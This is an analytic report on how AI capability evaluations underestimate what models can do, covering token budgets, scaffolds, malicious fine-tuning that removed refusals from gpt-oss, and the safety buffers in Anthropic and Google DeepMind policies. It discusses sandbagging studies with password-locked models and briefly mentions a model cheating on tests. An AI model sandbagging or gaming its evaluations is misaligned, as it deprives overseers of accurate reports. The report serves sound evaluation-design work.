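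Counting any correct answer as a success also favours the model, since a user without an answer key has to recognise which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. For the charter's purposes, counting any correct answer suits hacking better than biology, because an intruder finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may need weeks of lab work to find the good one.

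AISI also worked out how larger token budgets change time horizons on its cyber tasks, where a horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. These are factors of 6 and 7, or 2.6 and 2.8 doublings, while the imagined charter's whole buffer is two doublings. If the factor of 7 held at longer lengths, a model at the 160-hour danger line with the larger budget would measure about 23 hours with the smaller one and trigger nothing. The smaller budget is a realistic one, since AISI had used it for its own estimates of how fast cyber capability was growing.

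AISI said in May that the longest task in this suite was 12 hours, so the estimated 14-hour horizon is a slight extrapolation beyond the tasks the models attempted. The estimate is also for 80% horizons, while the charter uses 50% horizons. On the charter's curve, a 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, so both rise by the same factor if β is the same at both budgets. But a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which probably makes success fall more steeply with task length at the smaller budget. If so, β is higher at that budget and the 50% horizon would rise by more than a factor of 7.

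The gap also changes with each generation of models. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Inspectors who kept the same token budget from year to year to keep results comparable would underestimate the rate of progress, and the capability they missed would grow.

Testing agents on longer tasks would be expensive. On AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. No model completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, with fewer than 30 million tokens. At that rate of growth, a 160-hour task would need at least 130 to 240 million tokens per attempt. AISI's looser rule of thumb, billions of tokens for a week's work, gives an even higher figure.

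### When a bigger budget barely helped

A model can keep running out of tokens even when its token budget is not too small. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case. The UK and Australian AI institutes and the EU AI Office ran two openly available models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The budget was 2.5 million tokens, and each model tried every task ten times.

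Model E hit the token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens left its success rate almost unchanged, and returns had begun to diminish before 1 million. Seah and colleagues concluded that Model E was using its tokens unproductively, and that hitting the limit was a symptom of failure, not its cause. Model F usually gave up long before it reached the limit. Changing the prompt or removing individual tools had no significant effect on either model. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the output, made Model E perform worse.

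This result is consistent with AISI's larger gains, because a doubling is a much narrower test than a twentyfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues found that weaker models' scores sometimes level off early because the models are near the limit of their ability. Crediting the best of ten attempts would also have raised scores in the joint test. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. All of these would then have counted as solved.

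Spending more per attempt can raise a model's score on one kind of work and barely change it on another. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, with limits on the cost of each attempt. Its success rate on Cybench was 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with $2.10, roughly a doubling of its horizon by the odds formula. On a defensive exercise that involved searching security logs to reconstruct an intrusion, increasing the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues think defensive work depends more on disciplined use of tools than on the amount of reasoning. A charter that based its estimate of g on defensive tasks would underestimate the gap for attacks.

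### Scaffolds

In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial coding tools would produce longer time horizons than its own scaffolds, which sceptics often call too simple. It found no significant difference between its scaffolds and either Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of resamples, about what chance would give, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%.

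METR also checked whether the commercial tools had been short of tokens. Claude Code's curve had not clearly flattened, so METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. The comparison still has weaknesses. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for work in which a person checks in often, and GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5, not the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex, although it doubted the tuned version would have more than doubled the horizon.

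Scaffolds made a far larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. The score reflects how few moves the model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. These runs used different reasoning settings, but when both used the maximum setting, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%.

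The better score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. More reasoning did little to make up for a lack of memory. With its reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter and 35.2% in the standard scaffold.

An earlier experiment by OpenAI explains why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same effect on games that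 are not fully public.

Commercial scaffolds added little to METR's because METR's were already competent, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold left out something that Astra's developer had trained the model to use. METR saw a milder version of this in 2024, when two popular open-source scaffolds made GPT-4 perform noticeably worse than METR's simplest one did. A common scaffold lets inspectors compare laboratories fairly, which is why ARC Prize keeps its standard one. But a halt threshold concerns what a model can do with the best scaffold available, and the laboratory under inspection usually knows more about that scaffold than the inspectors do.

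### Extra training by an adversary

Developers who publish their models' weights have to assume that someone will train the models further, as a charter would have to assume after weights were stolen. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assessing open-weight models by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. In practice, it would treat an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower measured capability than it would a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

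The most detailed attempt to measure this capability came from OpenAI, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, on the same system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

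The biology scores rose substantially. The released model scored 0% on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer any of them. After extra training, it passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Asking many copies the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

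The hacking scores hardly improved. The trained model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error. Three other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points each. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach, which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to correct.

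OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the maliciously trained versions stayed below "High", the level at which, in biology, a model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. This conclusion warrants caution because OpenAI was judging its own product shortly before release. The technical limits that Wallace and colleagues list probably matter more. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were basic, and they did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result is therefore a good estimate of what a few months of competent effort could add in mid-2025, but a weak estimate of what a state could add.

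Refusals can distort scores far more than any of these methods. When Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, it refused 90.6% of attempts and scored 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero, which the researchers rightly attribute to a policy filter, not a lack of ability. An inspector who tested only the public version of either model would mostly measure the developer's safeguards.

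### The same weights or a newer model?

A rise in a published score counts towards the elicitation gap only if the model stayed the same, and reports often change both the model and the elicitation method. News coverage widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol was scored with the standard scaffold and Astra with the adapter, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch story made the same comparison without mentioning this difference.

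Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points come from moving from Sol to Astra within the standard scaffold, and the other 37.2 come from moving Astra to the adapter. This split depends on the order of the changes because the scaffold's effect differs between the models. On the public games, similar scaffold changes gave Sol only 25 points. If the same were true on the games behind the headline scores, changing the scaffold first would attribute fewer points to the scaffold and more to the new model.

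*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small shortfalls in testing compound. If a tester falls 10% short on each of nine independent aspects, such as tools, scaffold and reasoning settings, the test captures 0.9^9, or 39%, of what the model can do. The paper's worked example with published scores gives about 12%. This is a poor estimate for any one model because, as the paper notes, four of the example's factors also involve a change of model. The figure for a weaker scaffold, for instance, also reflects a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet.

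Developers can also change a model without changing its name. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from end to end. Someone who saw only the name might attribute the improvement to better testing, even though the weights had changed.

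The last column of the table gives the approximate factor by which the horizon rose. AISI estimated horizons directly, as did METR in its 2026 comparison. The other numbers come from the odds formula with β set to 1.

| Source | Model | What changed | Result | Same weights? | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 | Developer's further training | 5% to 30% | No | 8 |
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Better scaffolds | 30% to 38%, not significant | Yes | 1.4 |
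| AISI, 2026 | One recent model, cyber tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 40 minutes to 4 hours | Yes | 6 |
| Seah and colleagues, 2026 | Model E, Cybench | 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost no change | Yes | About 1 |
| Kassianik and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek v4 Flash, Cybench | $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt | 76.1% to 86.4% | Yes | 2 |
| METR, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Commercial scaffolds | No significant change | Yes | About 1 |
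| ARC Prize, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Developer's own scaffold features | 62.7% to 99.9% | Yes | Not comparable |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | gpt-oss, hacking | Malicious fine-tuning | Within the margin of error | No | About 1 |

Later work has often raised measured capability, but the gains are uneven and sometimes close to zero. They were large where the model had lacked something important in the first test, such as instruction training, tokens or memory, and small where a competent team had already supplied these. A two-doubling buffer would have covered most of the rows in which the weights stayed the same, but not the AISI row, which covers the cyber tasks that matter most for misuse. The studies can't give a meaningful average g, because researchers chose the models and tasks for many different reasons.

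If a gain comes from better elicitation, inspectors can close the gap by testing more thoroughly, or drafters can allow for it in the buffer. If it comes from a newer checkpoint, the earlier score may have been accurate for the earlier weights, and the remedy is to test more often. GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30% falls between these cases. Extra training after the main run changed the weights, but a rival state with a stolen copy could attempt similar training. A charter designed to guard against theft would therefore have to count that rise as part of the elicitation gap.

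## Can testers estimate what they have not yet found?

The comparisons in the previous section measured elicitation gaps after someone had narrowed them. Testers need an estimate while the gap is still open, because the buffer has to cover whatever they failed to find. In the earlier notation, they have s(e), the score from one method of elicitation, and want an upper limit on s*, the best score from any method. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces such a limit for a particular model in a particular setting. Testers can try to get one in five ways: raise the budget until the score levels off, practise on models with a known hidden ability, argue that they are better at elicitation than any attacker, forecast from past gains, or retest old models.

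### Raising the budget until the score levels off

A tester can give a model more tokens until its score stops rising, and treat that score as the model's limit. This assumes that the model lacked only tokens. The score is the best at any token budget for one prompt, one scaffold and one set of weights, and it may still be well below s*.

The test procedure can also cause the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues list caps on the number of turns, timeouts, poor handling of long histories and too few chances to revise an answer as possible causes. Their own experiment had a similar limit, a rule that ended a run after three near-identical answers. When models got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks before the token budget ran out. The curves carry a finished run's score forward to every larger budget, so the flat stretches on those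 benchmarks mostly come from runs that had already stopped. On TerminalBench, where about a third of the runs without feedback used up the budget, all six models were still improving.

The rule may have done no harm, because a model that gives the same answer three times may not be able to produce a better one. But on HealthBench, where every curve was flat, ten short runs did far better than one long one. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as a property of their procedure and don't rule out larger gains with other scaffolds or other ways of using the tokens.

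Inspectors can test a plateau in a model's score by changing one part of the procedure at a time, for example by restarting the model, lifting a turn limit or swapping the scaffold. If the score doesn't change, the plateau is better evidence of what the model can do. If the money runs out before the score levels off, as it did for all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, inspectors can only guess how the score would continue. Suppose a score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and an attacker could afford 100 times the inspectors' budget. Extending that trend adds 10 points, but the trend may not hold.

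### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Testers can grade an elicitation method on a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the researchers could measure the full ability. They then tried to recover it without the password, by further training. A convenient way to express the result is a recovery rate:

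R = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

An R of 0 means that the method recovered nothing, and an R of 1 means that it recovered everything the password unlocks.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each demonstration contains less information. On a task of explaining the mistake in a piece of code, the recovered performance was well below the password score. Training on demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in the others too.

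The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a mediocre model, performance often stopped improving far below the password score, no matter how many they supplied. They point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which was trained for those tests on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

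Greenblatt and colleagues also tried recovering the abilities without demonstrations, by rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the performance on the two coding tasks but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at mathematics and rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Inspectors would face a similar difficulty with a model more capable than any available demonstrator. Redwood Research adds that a model may do best with strategies no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so a model trained to copy people might do worse.

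Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with better-disguised models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, and none of the five methods fully rules it out as a cause of a low score. In the main round, the two locked models were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama that imitated an 8-billion-parameter version, one on a wide range of tasks and the other only on hacking puzzles.

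Prompting recovered little of the hidden ability. The testers tried examples and sixteen other prompts, and the broadly locked model gained less from them than some models with nothing hidden. Training each locked model on a stronger model's correct answer to one question from the same test recovered its full hidden ability. Training the models not to refuse recovered nothing, and training on a different test failed when the lock covered only one kind of task. Testers who relied on prompts, or on training in the wrong subject, could therefore have missed the ability.

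Training also raised some scores by more than the models had hidden. The password raised the second locked model's score on hacking puzzles by 13 points, but training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35, an R of roughly 2.7. Some models with nothing hidden gained about 10 points on other tests. Part of the excess may be luck, because the testers trained for many rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test itself, which creates the same bias as reporting the best of ten prompts. The rest may be real improvement from the training, and that improvement belongs in the elicitation gap only if the charter guards against stolen weights.

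These results probably understate how hard it would be to recover a naturally hidden ability. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), prompting and further training easily unlock the earlier password-locked models, so success on them may overstate how well a method works. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can already recover hidden abilities by further training on demonstrations. Inspectors may not have the weights, so a charter would have to give them that access or an equivalent service.

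A more basic limit is that a password hides only abilities that some prompt could bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their password-locked models give little indication of what tools, scaffolds or large training runs might add. A method could recover every locked ability and still miss gains like AISI's from larger token budgets or Astra's from a better scaffold.

### Outmatching the attackers

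For misuse by people, testers only need to outdo the likely attackers. Redwood Research describes how to judge this by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. The team has more people than all the likely attackers combined, and its members are probably more skilled. When researchers publish a better scaffold or training method, the team can use it too.

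The comparison has to include time and computing budget. Twenty inspectors testing a model for two weeks put in 40 person-weeks, while five people with a stolen copy put in about 260 over a year. The inspectors could still be ahead if they were much more skilled or had far more tokens. But skill may not make up for a short deadline. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the testers had 80 person-hours for the round that allowed training, and ran out of time before they trained any model on the hacking puzzles. The 35-point gain came from analysis after the exercise ended.

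The argument fails once a developer releases the weights. The testers then have to stand in for everyone who might improve the model, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can do this for "the entirety of the ML research community". In the summer of 2025, OpenAI simulated one well-funded attacker by maliciously training gpt-oss. Anyone who attacks with gpt-oss now can also use everything that others have published since. A thief who took the joint laboratory's weights would be in a similar position. A member state that left with a copy would be even harder to outmatch, because its researchers might have helped to build the model.

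Redwood Research suggests dividing a model's life into short periods, assuming that methods stay fixed within each period, and testing again as methods improve. This works only while the model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict access if a new scaffold makes the model dangerous, but nobody can restrict access to a stolen copy.

The comparison doesn't cover a model that behaves harmfully on its own, which Redwood Research treats as a separate problem. For such a model, testers would instead have to argue that whatever held it back in the test was also present in their training examples, and that the training removed it.

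### Forecasts and retests

Past gains offer a way to estimate gains that nobody has made yet. If better methods multiply the time horizon of a fixed set of weights by r each year, and an attacker could use those weights for T years, the elicitation gap expressed as a ratio is

g = r^T

The estimated gap is very sensitive to r. At a rate of 1.4 a year, the gap after three years is a factor of 2.7, and at a rate of 2 it is a factor of 8. The imagined charter's 40-hour trigger fails above a factor of 4, so a modest difference in the estimated rate would determine whether the trigger works.

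To estimate r properly, forecasters would need to test the same weights at several dates, on tasks that resemble the harm. Epoch AI's 2023 review measures gains in training compute, so deriving a yearly rate for hacking from it would require several more assumptions. Forecasters could show their uncertainty by giving a range, and the charter could use the value they think the gap has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Later tests would show whether such forecasts had been too low too often.

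Gains from a technique can also shrink or grow as models change. A forecast based on what worked best on the older models in McFadyen and colleagues' study would have overestimated the gains from making many short attempts and underestimated the gains from long ones, although a trend across only six models is rough. Testers have no past results for a technique that nobody has invented yet, as was once true of tools and long chains of reasoning.

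Retesting old models would supply much of the missing data. Inspectors would keep the weights of each model they tested, run them again a year or two later with the best methods then available, and compare the new horizon with the old one on the same tasks. The ratio of the two measures the past gap directly, without assumptions about who the attackers are. Leaked answers are also less of a problem because old weights can't contain solutions to tasks written after training ended, though an agent that can search the web might still find them.

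McFadyen and colleagues similarly ran models from May 2025 to March 2026 with the same large token budgets, but they took the smaller-budget scores from those runs rather than from tests made when each model came out. Their results also show that a retest has to specify its conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain over the usual budget was 15.5 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't.

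The gap found by retesting an old model may be a poor guide to the gap in a new one. The two oldest models' scores on FrontierMath levelled off early, so inspectors who had retested only those models would have concluded that larger budgets would barely improve the newer ones' scores. A retest also measures only the part of the gap that today's methods can reveal, and it comes too late to inform the inspectors' current decision about a new model's training. The laboratory would have to store old weights securely for years, which would give a thief more to steal.

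### How far the tests lag behind

None of these methods determines how many tests the inspectors need, or at what levels of difficulty. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places every capability on a single scale of danger and assumes that testers can order their tests along it. An AI model whose real level is y always fails tests above y, so there are no false positives, but it may also fail tests below y because tests are imperfect. The testers' estimate ŷ is the highest level at which the AI model passes a test.

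The function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at level u. The estimate stays at or below some level x only if all the tests between x and y miss the capability. Bova and colleagues assume that a miss at one level is no evidence about another, which gives

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

If the sensitivity is k at every level, this becomes e^(−k(y−x)). The average shortfall, y minus the expected estimate, is then (1 − e^(−ky))/k, which approaches 1/k as y grows. When y is large, testers who double the sensitivity of their tests therefore roughly halve the shortfall. If they add no tests for higher levels of danger, sensitivity drops at those levels and the shortfall grows.

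Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5. They compare two testing regimes, whose results match sensitivities (k) of about 2 and 0.5. If real danger rises by one unit per time step, the sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weak ones after 1.5. The weak tests' average is below 1/k = 2 because it counts only crossings detected before real danger reaches 10. The table gives the chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing by then. The near-zero value in the table comes from the formula.

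| Where the tests are | Chance of a missed crossing, sensitive tests | Chance of a missed crossing, weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good at every level | Almost zero | Just under 0.1 |
| Almost none above level 6, threshold at 5 | About 0.1 | About 0.4 |
| Almost none above level 6, threshold set higher than that | Over 0.8 | Over 0.8 |

The last row is closest to current practice with time horizons, because METR's suite stops far short of the imagined danger line. In the model, good tests below the threshold can't make up for missing tests above it, because only a pass at or above the threshold reveals a crossing. Lowering the threshold gives the tests more chances to detect a crossing. But if all the tests are near the threshold, testers see no trend as danger approaches. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

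They stress that their numbers are illustrative and that the assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also found it too difficult to work out the sensitivity of real tests from the evaluations published by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. False positives do happen, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and would raise the estimate.

For elicitation, the assumption that tests miss independently matters most. A poor scaffold or a small token budget can make a model fail every long task at once, and then adding more long tasks raises k on paper without reducing the shortfall. A simple correction is to suppose that poor elicitation lowers the model's whole performance by c units before any test begins. The average estimate is then roughly

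y − c − 1/k

If one unit is one doubling of the time horizon, the two sensitivities above give 1/k values of half a doubling and two doublings. At one doubling every four months, these equal about two and eight months of progress. AISI's sevenfold gain from larger token budgets corresponds to a c of 2.8 doublings, or about eleven months. Inspectors who kept the smaller budget and paid for more tasks instead would not have reduced that part of the lag.

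## Which buffers have companies and rule-makers adopted?

Anthropic in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024 each adopted a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Both have since replaced the number with a general promise to act early, and most other rule-writers never set a number. Drafters of a charter will find few other buffer sizes in existing rules, so it matters how the companies chose theirs and why they dropped them.

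### Anthropic's factor of six

Anthropic (2023) published its buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it averaged a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities exceeded the safeguards in place.

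The buffer was meant to keep a company from training a model past the dangerous level before it had test results. This could happen if tests were set to trigger exactly at that level, because developers train models in large steps and serious tests take time, partly because testers probably have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a slightly lower level, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training.

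The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests because a model can narrowly miss the trigger. Let D be the effective compute at which a model reaches the danger line, B the buffer and k the test interval, both as factors. The trigger sits at D/B. A model that falls just short of it can go on training until its effective compute has grown k times, so the next test may find it as high as

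(k/B) × D

With k at 4 and B at 6, the model's effective compute is two thirds of D when the tests begin. It must still grow by half to reach the line, and this margin lets training continue safely while the testers work. If the run took 60 days to reach the two-thirds point at a steady rate, the testers would have another 30. With a buffer of 4, the model would reach the line on the day the tests began, and with a buffer of 3 it would already be a third past it.

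In the worst case, any ability that the tests miss has to fit within the same factor of 1.5. The typical technique in Epoch AI's review gave a much larger gain than that, so missing a single one could use up the whole remainder. Anthropic dealt with part of this problem elsewhere in its policy. It counted a model as level 3 if the best techniques it knew could bring the model to that level for less than 1% of the training cost, and it wanted testers to work close to its best elicitation. The 1% allowance would have covered many of the techniques that Epoch AI reviewed, but not the most expensive. Anthropic also expected that higher levels might need a test at every doubling, or a wider buffer to allow for progress in elicitation.

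How much time a factor of six gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a worked example of ninefold growth a year, threefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, and the fourfold test interval accounts for seven and a half of them. If time horizons double every four months, ten months is roughly 2.4 doublings, slightly more than the imagined charter's two. But the ninefold figure is an illustration, and effective compute grows much faster than that within a single training run.

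A triggered test did not automatically end the run. If Anthropic already had the next level's safeguards, it would switch them on and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and analyse the model, and the outcome depended on what the analysis showed:

| Finding | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|
| The tests were too cautious, leaving a buffer wider than six, and the model was not close to the next level | Write new tests, update the policy, then resume |
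| The model was close to the next level | Keep training paused until it had defined the following level and put the required safeguards in place |
| The model had already passed the level | Lock down the weights at once and decide whether to delete them |

The policy therefore combined an early halt with a review that could lift it, and the factor of six was both a target and an upper limit. If the company learned after release that its tests had failed to draw out a model's full capabilities, it would stop sales to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary, since a model that could pass the early tests might still be well below the dangerous level.

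### What replaced the number

Anthropic dropped the factor of six in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. According to the current policy's change log, it did so because specific methods may go out of date as research moves on, and the science of evaluation was too immature for confident predictions about "the precise buffer" a model needs. The company kept the fourfold test interval but lengthened the three-month one to six months, since quarterly tests had pushed its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That problem would be worse for a charter whose member states had to agree on every change.

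In the terms of the imagined charter, the same revision moved one trigger from an early-halt design to a warning design. Under the 2023 policy, early signs of autonomous replication called for level 3 safeguards. From October 2024, the same signs were a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that abilities at that level needed the stronger safeguards.

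Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to make a case that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold, meaning that it was unlikely to get there without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. If the company couldn't make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so the rule seems to work as a buffer that puts the burden of proof on the company. This is stricter than a numerical trigger in one respect, because poor tests count against the developer. A badly elicited score of 30 hours would pass under the imagined charter's 40-hour trigger, but under version 2.2 the company would have to show that the score reflected the model's ability and that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of it. However, the company also judged whether its own case was good enough.

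Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still left room for something like a buffer. Anthropic included headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned a model in the months after testing, but admitted that research gave little basis for estimating the effect. Testers also had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise scores before the next round. When a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase. That discretion was needed because the full increase would take such a model far past the threshold.

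One checkpoint in version 2.2 used task length, the same unit as the imagined charter. Anthropic would test whether a model could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. If it could not, the company considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out. The lower of these was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met, or be close to meeting, its level 3 security standard, publish an update on its progress and start testing for the full research thresholds. If those thresholds lay at the imagined 160 hours, an 8-hour checkpoint would be more than four doublings below them. The company never expressed them as a time horizon, so nobody can work out how wide this buffer was.

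Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force from July 2026, has no numerical buffer and no set of tests that triggers a pause. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it argues that its decisions are justified. Its threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company says that the onset of dramatic self-improvement is hard to define, and that it "may be sensible" to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards, but it has not set any in the policy.

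A doubling in the speed of progress is an especially awkward threshold because nobody can confirm it until some of the faster progress has already happened. Anthropic partly addresses this by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones. It firmly commits to delaying development only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over all competitors or strong evidence that they have adequate safeguards, though it says it may pause in other cases too.

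### Google DeepMind's moving alert

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose heightened risk without extra safeguards. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

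This buffer looks the same size as Anthropic's but leaves less room, because it equals the test interval. With k and B both at 6, a model that narrowly missed the trigger could be at the critical level when the next tests began, leaving no buffer for training during the tests. On the plainest reading, the buffer also covered either a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning, but not both, and a model could make nearly that much progress on both between two rounds of tests. However, Google DeepMind stated its buffer as confidence that a model at that distance from the critical level would pass the test. This is a more demanding promise than placing a trigger at that distance, because a test that such models often failed would not meet it. The company also counted any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding as part of a model's capability.

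Google DeepMind's response was looser than Anthropic's. If a model passed the early tests before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development, or adopt extra procedures such as more precise tests.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped its earlier interval of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute. It introduced the term "alert threshold" for a test result that flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next tests. The safety buffer therefore has to last until the next test. The company said it might test more often, or move the threshold, if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. If an alert revealed risks that available safeguards could not handle, the response plan might put deployment or further development on hold.

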